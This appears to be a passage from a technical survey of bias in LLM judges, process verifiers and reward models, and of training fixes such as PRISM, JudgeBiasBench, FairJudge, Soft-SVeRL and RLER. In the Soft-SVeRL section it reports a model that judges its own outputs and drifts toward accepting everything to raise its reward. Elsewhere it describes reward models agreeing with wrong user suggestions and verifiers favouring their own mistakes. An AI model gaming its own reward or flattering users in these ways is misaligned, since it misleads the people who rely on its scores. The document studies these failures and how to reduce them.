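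Imbalance alone also poorly explains the Qwen verifier's false positive rate. Its developers trained it on labels from Monte Carlo estimation and an LLM judge, not on PRM800K. When Agrawal and colleagues trained it further with cross-entropy on matched correct and wrong steps, the rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%.

### PRISM's loss, lookahead pairs and curriculum

PRISM compares two candidates for the next step, $y_t^+$ (correct) and $y_t^-$ (wrong), after the same problem $x$ and earlier steps $y_{<t}$. Its step-contrastive loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to steps:

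$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{<t},y_t^+) - r(x,y_{<t},y_t^-)\big).$$

Suppose the correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong one, which differs only in its final arithmetic, scores 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's score down about ten times as strongly as the contrastive loss, which only has to widen the gap between the two scores. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such a strong push would also damage the score of the valid reasoning the two steps share.

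Like any Bradley-Terry loss, it doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, which matters when a system compares steps from different solutions or applies a fixed threshold.

PRM800K yields about 26,000 suitable pairs. To get more, PRISM uses temporal lookahead, which takes a later step from the same solution and labels it wrong at the current point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root is labelled wrong if it comes before the simplification. This raises the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Temporal lookahead also trains the verifier to reject true statements that come early, which could penalise a capable solver that legitimately skips routine algebra.

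The curriculum sorts pairs by how much higher the correct step scores than the wrong one. Training starts with gaps of 0.5 to 1 and ends with gaps of 0.1 to 0.2. The curriculum keeps 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues drop every pair in which the wrong step already scores higher because such pairs make training unstable. The dropped pairs contain the most serious false positives, which PRISM can therefore correct only indirectly.

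### What PRISM gained and lost

The PRMBench results show how much each part contributed:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen verifier, unchanged | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, with curriculum | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The curriculum made little difference on the small dataset. Most of the improvement came from using the contrastive loss and the lookahead pairs together. Another verifier, ReasonEval-7B, showed a similar trade-off over the curriculum, with false positives falling from 78.8% to 61.7% and false negatives rising from 4.2% to 13.6%.

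PRISM accepted about 2,900 fewer wrong steps than the original verifier but rejected roughly 6,000 more correct ones. The percentage change was smaller for correct steps, but PRMBench contains far more of them. PRISM still did more than apply a stricter threshold, because the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong steps rose from 63% to 70%. At most thresholds, it also had a better combination of the two error rates than the original verifier.

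But PRISM's scores on PRMBench may overstate how good it is. Song and colleagues built the benchmark by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, the source of PRISM's training pairs, so the benchmark and the pairs may share problems and even steps. PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as errors even when the mathematics is right, and these make up roughly a quarter of its wrong steps. PRISM's largest gain was on circular reasoning, where its score rose from 55.0 to 66.0. Lookahead pairs could explain that gain, because they train a verifier to detect steps in the wrong place.

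On ProcessBench, the gain largely disappeared. (The paper's table appears to swap the labels of the two accuracy columns. The figures below follow its text, which reports that PRISM accepted fewer wrong steps but also fewer correct ones.)

| Problems | Verifier | First error found | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Original | 71.0% | 96.4% | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | PRISM | 73.4% | 93.8% | 82.4 |
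| MATH | Original | 67.0% | 91.1% | 77.2 |
| MATH | PRISM | 72.6% | 82.0% | 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Original | 54.6% | 85.5% | 66.7 |
| OlympiadBench | PRISM | 58.5% | 72.6% | 64.8 |

On olympiad problems, PRISM found the error in 4 more of every 100 faulty solutions but rejected 13 more of every 100 correct ones. It had a similar loss on Omni-MATH, another set of hard problems. PRISM therefore overcorrected on hard problems, where correct steps are more likely to look unfamiliar.

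PRMBench tests more directly how verifiers score unusual correct steps, using alternative solutions to the same problem. PRISM's score on these fell slightly, from 99.7 to 98.7. Its score for detecting wrong statements made with high confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6. This drop could be an early sign that the verifier gives more weight to a confident tone, but the score also falls when a verifier rejects more correct steps, which PRISM does.

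### False positives and downstream accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues accept more false negatives because they consider them less harmful. Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects whole solutions, a share $p$ of the solutions are correct, and the false positive and false negative rates are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As N grows, the chance that best-of-N returns a correct solution approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

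If the false positive rate $\alpha$ is zero, the limit is 1, and false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. Otherwise, false negatives also lower the limit. If $p = 0.3$ and we treat the PRMBench rates as rates for whole solutions, the limit rises from 37% for the original verifier to 44% for PRISM. It would be 48% if PRISM rejected no correct solutions.

In experiments, PRISM raised accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N and by up to 22% in guided search, where the verifier picks which partial solutions to extend. The tests covered 100 problems from MATH-500, the AIME 2024 competition and a coding benchmark. The improvement was larger for solutions from a Llama model than for those from Qwen, the verifier's own model family.

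Agrawal and colleagues also trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, once with each verifier:

| Verifier | GSM8K | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| PRISM | 42.5% | 9.6% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The 11-point gain on GSM8K is large. The AMC figures are consistent with 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83, so that difference is less certain. Without results for the policy before training, we can't tell whether either verifier improved it. As in the ProcessBench results, the gains were on easier problems, and accuracy on olympiad problems fell.

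### Using correctness labels to find remaining bias

A longer response may win in preference data for a good reason. Step labels remove much of that ambiguity. Evaluators can check whether a verifier accepts long steps as often as short ones among the steps that experts marked correct, then repeat the check among those marked wrong. This requires no rewriting of the text. Neither the CoLD paper nor the PRISM paper breaks down errors this way.

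Murugaboopathy and colleagues came close when they had GPT-5-mini, a prompted LLM judge, rate the steps from PRM800K:

| Step length (characters) | Correct according to annotators | Accepted by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 90.4% | 80.3% |
| 50–100 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| 100–200 | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| 200–500 | 92.1% | 62.2% |

In the last group, GPT-5-mini must have rejected at least 32% of the correct steps. Its bias against long steps is the opposite of the one CoLD corrects, so a length penalty would make it worse. Position may explain some of the effect, since long steps tend to come late in a solution and GPT-5-mini was also much too strict on late steps. Only 3% of all steps were longer than 200 characters.

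Labels can also show when a correction has only moved a verifier's threshold for accepting steps. After Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how it had been misjudging steps, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7% on an unbalanced sample, where accepting every step would have scored 91.6%. On a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Two verifiers that they trained with extra weight on wrong steps show the trade-off between catching wrong steps and overall accuracy. One caught 59.5% of the wrong steps with an overall accuracy of 66.2%, and the other caught 21.4% with an accuracy of 86.1%.

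These checks depend on accurate labels. If annotators share a bias with the verifier, comparing its scores with their labels won't reveal that bias. Monte Carlo labels can also mark a step as correct because it helps the completing model reach the answer, even if the step's reasoning is unsound.

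## Judges trained to resist position, style and self-preference bias

An LLM judge usually reads two responses in one prompt, so it can have a position bias, and other text in the prompt can also sway it. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it can't have a position bias, but it shares most of the other weaknesses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests both kinds of model for twelve biases, and then trained both kinds to resist those biases.

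### Twelve biases and how JudgeBiasBench creates them

A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 is wrong but not necessarily biased. Zhou and colleagues call a verdict biased only when it changes with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the responses stays the same. They sort these irrelevant features into four groups and create each bias in a different way.

| Group | Biases | Change to an ordinary pair |
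|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, concrete detail | A language model adds the feature to the worse response and weakens it in the better one |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse response, or a line such as "let me think about it" comes just before it |
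| Presentation | Position | The worse response moves from second place to first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | A statement of identity comes before the better response |

Self-preference is not among the twelve.

For each bias, Zhou and colleagues started from 500 human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote some of the responses. Pairs with a rewrite or an identity statement stayed in the benchmark only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked the response that humans had chosen higher. This left 4,504 pairs. Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95% had the intended feature and 97% kept the original order of quality.

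In the identity tests, three of the reward models reversed about a third of their correct verdicts when the statement concerned gender and 39% to 55% when it concerned race. These results are harder to interpret than those of the other tests. An AI system that begins an answer about decimals with "I am a woman" has written something irrelevant and untrue, so a judge could mark the answer down without being biased against women. Comparing statements about different groups would show how much of the reversal is due to discrimination.

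### What the bias sensitivity rate counts

The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}.$$

Among 18 existing models, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned for judging. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted the rate poorly. Two reward models that were both right on 83% of those pairs had rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

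The BSR counts flips in only one direction, and any judge will change some close verdicts when the text changes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, the better of those two reward models, went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243. That difference could be chance (p = 0.056), so most of its 11.4% BSR looks like instability on close pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, which clearly indicates bias.

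Like Kim and colleagues' length-controlled accuracy, the BSR can't detect overcorrection. A judge that rejected every assertive response would have a BSR of zero in the assertiveness test.

### Two objectives, with and without biased examples

To make training data, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra rejected responses to prompts from a separate preference dataset. Each was meant to look plausible, contain a subtle error and display one of the biases prominently. For example, when a user asks for 2 plus 2 "but spooky", the extra response says the answer is "undoubtedly" 666. GPT-4o then rechecked every example and discarded the 11.9% in which the chosen response was no longer the best. For the context and position biases, the researchers changed the prompt or the order of the responses instead.

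They trained reward models with two objectives. The hinge loss compares the chosen response's score $s^+$ with one rejected response's score $s^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

The margin $m$ was 1, so a pair stops affecting training once the chosen response leads by a point. InfoNCE, a loss from contrastive learning, compares the chosen response with all the rejected ones together:

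$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tilde s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th biased response, and the temperature $\tau$ was 0.5. With no biased responses, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with every score divided by $\tau$.

InfoNCE pushes down hardest on the rejected response with the highest score. Suppose the chosen response scores 2, an ordinary rejected response scores 1 and a biased rejected response scores 1.8. The formula gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.07 and 0.37, so the gradient pushes the biased response down about five times as hard as the ordinary one. The hinge loss would push down only the biased response, because the ordinary one is already a full point behind the chosen response.

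Crossing the two objectives with the two kinds of data gave these results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Objective and data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Hinge, with biased examples | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 88.9% | 63.1% | 71.6% | 71.2% |
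| InfoNCE, ordinary | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| InfoNCE, with biased examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 71.3% |

Adding the biased examples to the training data lowered the BSR by 18.9 points under the hinge loss and 18.2 under InfoNCE. Switching from the hinge loss to InfoNCE lowered it by 2.9 points without the examples and 2.2 with them. The examples account for nearly nine-tenths of the total reduction, and the objective's effect is so small that it might be due to variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues describe the two contributions as complementary, which is true but makes them sound more equal than they are.

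The examples also had to target the biases. OffsetBias, an older dataset of attractive but wrong answers, lowered the hinge model's rate only to 29.6%.

Scores on the general benchmarks (the last four columns) changed little, except on JudgeBench, where accuracy fell by four points when InfoNCE training included the biased examples but rose by two under the hinge loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method also scored four points lower on JudgeBench than the ordinary hinge model, though it cut the BSR from 31.2% to 9.3%. The hinge loss with biased examples is a reasonable choice among these models, since it does better on JudgeBench, although its BSR is two points worse.

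### A reversal that the BSR misses

After training on the biased examples, the reward models were more accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals. With InfoNCE, Qwen's accuracy was 80.5% on the biased pairs and 75.5% on the originals, and Llama's was 83.7% and 77.2%. If the added features had no effect on the score, each model's two figures should be about the same.

The trained models had probably begun to penalise the features. For the superficial biases, GPT-4o had always put the feature in the losing response, as in RewardExplainer's targeted pairs. Gemini's filter might have made the biased pairs slightly easier, since it removed those that a strong judge got wrong, but all 18 existing models, including the strongest, were still less accurate on them.

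The rates for the Qwen model imply that about 9% of all verdicts went from right to wrong and about 14% from wrong to right. The BSR includes only the right-to-wrong changes. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss the reversal.

### The same data with reinforcement learning

The LLM judges first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias, then trained with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, with 0.5 subtracted for a badly formatted answer. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

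| Training | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Imitation only | 26.4% | 68.8% | 41.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |
| GRPO only | 12.7% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Both, without biased examples | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Both, with biased examples | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

Ordinary training reduced the BSR by six points, and adding biased examples reduced it by another ten. The final model outperformed the untrained judge on every benchmark, but it scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on all four general benchmarks than a model given the same training without biased examples. This loss is due to de-biasing, and it grows with the proportion of biased examples. When there were as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, accuracy on RMB fell to 53.2%.

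Written reasoning helped somewhat. A judge trained in the first stage to give only the verdict ended with a BSR of 14.3%. The trained LLM judge showed the same reversal as the reward models, with higher accuracy on biased pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%).

### FairJudge's three stages

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a separate training stage for each fault they wanted to correct. They started from Qwen3-VL models and built about 16,000 examples from the records of an earlier judge, JudgeLM.

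FairJudge first learns, through supervised training, to apply an explicit rubric and to write its reasoning before its verdict. It then trains with DPO on pairs of judgements about the same answers. The preferred judgement follows the rubric, and the rejected one is meant to show a bias after a change in the answers' order, length or format, or in which model supplied the judgement. In practice, the preferred judgement comes from a stronger judge and the rejected one from the current model or a weaker model. The two can therefore differ in skill as well as bias, and any bias in the stronger judge passes to FairJudge.

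The third stage uses GRPO to make the judge consistent between pairwise mode, where it compares two answers, and pointwise mode, where it scores one answer at a time. A pairwise verdict earns 2 points if it agrees with the reference scores. A pointwise score earns 2 points minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of zero. The reward doesn't compare the judge's outputs with each other, so a judge can contradict itself and still earn points. If the reference scores are 8 and 7, a judge that correctly picks the first answer in pairwise mode but scores the answers 7 and 8 in pointwise mode earns 2 points for the verdict and 1 for each score, out of a possible 6.

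Consistency between the two modes rose from 60.6% for the original 8-billion-parameter model to 65.5% for FairJudge, so about a third of its judgements still conflict. Agreement with human annotators on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out the DPO stage lowered agreement by 1.1 to 3.4 points on three test sets, with the largest drop on a benchmark built with the same pipeline as the training data.

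Yang and colleagues directly measure only one fault, this inconsistency between modes. They mention reductions in selected biases in their abstract, but they report no separate results for position, length, format or the source of the text. A judge can agree with humans more often because it has become better at judging, so the agreement figures don't show which of these biases fell. The usual swap test would have shown whether position bias did.

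### Verifiers that accept their own mistakes

Neither project tested whether a judge favours its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in verifiers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 language models and nine benchmarks with known answers. Each verifier checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The verifiers worked from a prompt alone, with no training against bias.

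Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. That share is the best-of-N limit given earlier for PRISM. If a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, 83% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 23 points. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong solutions, the gain falls to 7 points.

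Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their families, and slightly fewer from other families. Reinforcement learning for reasoning widened this difference, making the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models much better solvers but also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's writing resembled their own, as measured by embedding similarity. Lu and colleagues recommend using a verifier from a different family than the solver.

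Favouritism is one possible reason, and prior self-checking is another. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work will have removed the mistakes it can recognise, so a second look is unlikely to catch the rest.

### How much of this is self-preference

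Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that the standard tests of self-preference have a related flaw. These tests use questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and count every vote for the judge's answer as unjustified. But these questions are also hard for the judge, so it may pick the worse answer no matter who wrote it.

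Their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference. Let $s(a,b)$ be the probability that the judge votes for $a$ over $b$. The corrected measure is

$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R),$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's answer, $o_K$ the substitute and $o_R$ the reference. If the judge votes for its own bad answers 40% of the time and for the substitutes 36% of the time, the older tests would record 40 points of self-preference and the corrected one 4.

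Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 |
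| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | XSum summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Larger models tended to keep more of this excess, and most judges still had a significant excess on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The control is imperfect because two answers that both lose to the reference may not be equally bad, especially on open-ended tasks, where other language models decided which answer was better. Restricting the substitutes to those with the same wrong answer, or to models of similar accuracy, gave similar results, which is reassuring. Also, if some substitutes come from the judge's own model family, the subtraction removes any preference for the family's style, so the excess measures a preference for the judge's own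 text over text from related models as well as unrelated ones.

Claims to have removed self-preference need this control both before and after the correction. If training lowers a judge's votes for its own bad answers from 45% to 25%, and its votes for the substitutes from 42% to 22%, the older measure falls by 20 points but the excess stays at 3 points. The judge has improved on hard questions, but its self-preference is unchanged. Roytburg and colleagues retested one such claim, that a judge shows less self-preference when it writes out its reasoning first. With the control, the effect was inconsistent, and the excess grew for some Qwen models.

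Lu and colleagues' comparison has the same confound. A verifier's own wrong solutions all come from problems it failed, whereas other model families' wrong solutions include some to problems it can solve. This must account for part of the difference in acceptance. The cause hardly matters for best-of-N, since a verifier that misses its own mistakes adds little whether it favors its own solutions or can't solve the problems. But someone trying to fix this through training would need to know the cause.

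### When one set of weights both writes and judges

When reinforcement learning rewards a model based on its own verdicts, training can make the model more tolerant of mistakes. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to follow instructions. Another language model turned each prompt into a checklist. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" would produce three items. The verifier answered yes or no to each item, and the basic reward was the share of yes answers.

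With a separate, fixed verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores higher. When one set of weights $\theta$ does both jobs, the average reward can change in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_y r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y).$$

The first sum comes from writing different responses, and the second from scoring the same responses more generously. In an invented example, half of the responses meet a requirement, and the verifier accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest, for an average reward of 0.60. Raising the share of responses that meet the requirement to 60% would increase the reward to 0.66. Keeping the original responses but accepting 50% of the bad ones would increase it to 0.70.

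Greater leniency also weakens the signal for writing better responses, because good and bad ones score more alike. If the verifier outputs yes for every response, all responses in a GRPO group get the same reward and their advantages are zero. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. They add that the verifier is likely to be overconfident about the responses the policy generates most easily, since the verifier and the policy come from the same model.

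In one experiment, joint training without safeguards lowered the IFEval score from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps. The frozen verifier was too weak to improve the policy but didn't harm it, which suggests that the shared weights caused the collapse in joint training.

The corrected objective has three terms:

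$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}.$$

$\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ rewards responses according to the checklist. $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ trains the verifier on examples with known labels and on recent responses for which repeated verdicts mostly agreed. $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ counteracts the drift directly by penalising the yes votes given to responses that failed at least one checklist item.

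The penalty can also discourage correct yes votes. For example, if a response about Paris has three bullet points but uses the word "travel", the penalty discourages the correct yes votes on the other two items. A large $\lambda_p$ could therefore make the verifier too strict, and the results are consistent with that. Each trained version below had 100 steps of training.

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
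| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes per item, $\lambda_p = 0.5$ | 74.8% |
| The same, $\lambda_p = 0.1$ | 75.6% |
| Labelled and recent examples, 3 votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled and recent examples, 8 votes | 77.0% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points and the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The safeguarded runs were only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't establish that the penalty would keep limiting the drift indefinitely. The method still needs outside labels for the verifier. A separate verifier with 20 billion parameters brought the same policy to 82.4% in 200 steps.

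### An ensemble instead of labels

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tried to remove the dependence on a single model without using any labels. They worked on mathematics, where a policy can reward itself by sampling several solutions and treating the most common answer as correct. When the policy is confidently wrong, this majority vote rewards the mistake. For example, if five of eight solutions give the wrong answer 12 and three give the right answer 10, each of the five wrong solutions earns a point and the three right ones earn nothing.

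In a controlled experiment with simple arithmetic, Tan and colleagues corrupted the true rewards in different ways. With the amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. (This supports PRISM's priority on false positives, at least in training.)

Their method, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), pools the votes of two policies. If the second policy gives 10 in six of its eight solutions and 12 in two, the combined shares are 56% for 10 and 44% for 12, and the right answer wins. The reward for a solution is then

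$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r^{\text{soft}} + \alpha\, r^{\text{hard}},$$

where $r^{\text{soft}}$ is the answer's share of the pooled votes, $r^{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ rises with the ensemble's confidence. A divided vote therefore leaves some credit for the minority answer. RLER also trains on fewer of the winning solutions when confidence is low, and merges the two policies into one model at the end.

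The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| LLM judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote of one policy | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
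| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER recovered most of the benefit of true answers by getting the model to answer correctly more often on problems it could already solve. It did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve, since the last column fell two points from its starting value.

Soft-SVeRL and RLER suit different tasks. RLER's voting requires short answers that a program can match, so it can't replace a checklist for open-ended instructions. Soft-SVeRL handles those instructions but needs labelled examples. An ensemble protects only against mistakes that its members don't share. When the pooled majority was wrong, RLER's selection of solutions reduced the average reward error from 65.5% to 50.5%, so wrong answers still received a lot of reward. The final merge requires policies with the same architecture, so RLER can't use the unrelated model families that Lu and colleagues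 found to be the best verifiers.

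## Retests of finished reward models

Most of the results so far come from reward models that researchers trained to test their own methods. A developer who downloads a finished reward model needs to know which biases it has and whether an edit can remove them without retraining. Fein and colleagues audited five finished models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which uses one training pipeline on different base models. The other two are a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older model from 2023 built on the language model DeBERTa.

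### Verbose answers to mathematics problems

The length test compares correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, both concise and verbose, with wrong answers. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Correct answer, concise | Correct answer, verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
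| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of equal length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers. The AllenAI model preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one almost half the time.

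Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the verbose versions, and some may contain new mistakes that deserve a lower score. Padding may also deserve a lower score, but not one below that of a wrong answer.

The developers of the newer models had curated their preference data against verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can reverse the bias. Their audit does not isolate curation as the cause, because it tests no model both with and without curation, and the newer models also differ from the DeBERTa model in architecture and training data. Curation can't fully explain the penalty, which ranges from 7.5 to 13.9 points among the three Skywork models even though they share a pipeline.

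The reversal also seems to depend on why an answer is long. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each of 807 mathematics problems from a small Llama model. For the four newer reward models, the within-prompt correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and 0.03. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the three Skywork models tended to score longer answers slightly higher, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, and only the AllenAI model tended to score them slightly lower. The newer models therefore penalise heavily padded mathematics solutions much more clearly than length in general.

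### Hedged answers and wrong suggestions

Two more tests used multiple-choice questions from four datasets. In one, the correct answer began with a hedge, and in the other, the user's message suggested an answer. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got right without a suggestion, so a model that agreed with a wrong suggestion had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
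|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one on only 26.5% of the mathematics questions. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. Training a policy on these scores would strongly discourage hedges, including justified ones.

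Agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 63%. Some of this agreement may reflect instability rather than sycophancy. The DeBERTa model had answered all of these questions correctly, yet when the user suggested the right answer, it gave that answer only 60% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt seems to be enough to make it less accurate. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it accepted nearly every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones.

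### Projecting a bias out of the hidden state

Fein and colleagues then asked whether each bias has a simple form inside the network. They took the final hidden state for many examples with a feature, such as verbose answers, and for matching examples without it. Subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$. Null-space projection removes the part of any hidden state $h$ that lies along such directions:

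$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha \sum_{k} (p_k^{\top} h)\, p_k.$$

The directions $p_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and $\alpha = 1$ removes them completely. Suppose a verbose answer's hidden state extends 5 units along the length direction and a concise answer's extends 2, and the reward head (the layer that produces the score) subtracts 0.3 points per unit. The verbose answer then scores 0.9 points lower than the concise one because of length. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that difference, and $\alpha = 0.5$ halves it.

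Projection can also show how a reward model stores a bias. If removing one direction closes the gap in a test and leaves other abilities intact, the model stored most of that bias in a simple form. This was largely true of length. After projection, the gap between accuracy on verbose and concise answers shrank from 34.2 points to 0.8 for the DeBERTa model, from 25.0 to 6.4 for the AllenAI model and from 13.9 to 3.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, though only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on concise answers barely changed in the newer models. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose answers fell to 46.6%, so its earlier success on them had come from length alone.

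Projection reduced the penalty for hedging to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. But on the mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, the model rightly scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one every time before projection and only 59.9% of the time afterwards.

Results with explicit confidence labels gave similar grounds for caution. For each correct response, the researchers recorded which label ("confidence: low", "medium" or "high") led the model to score it highest, and correlated that label with whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where the direction evidently carried useful information about correctness.

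Position bias decreases less consistently. In these models, it is a sensitivity to the order of the options listed in the prompt, not the order of the responses. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for the DeBERTa model but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

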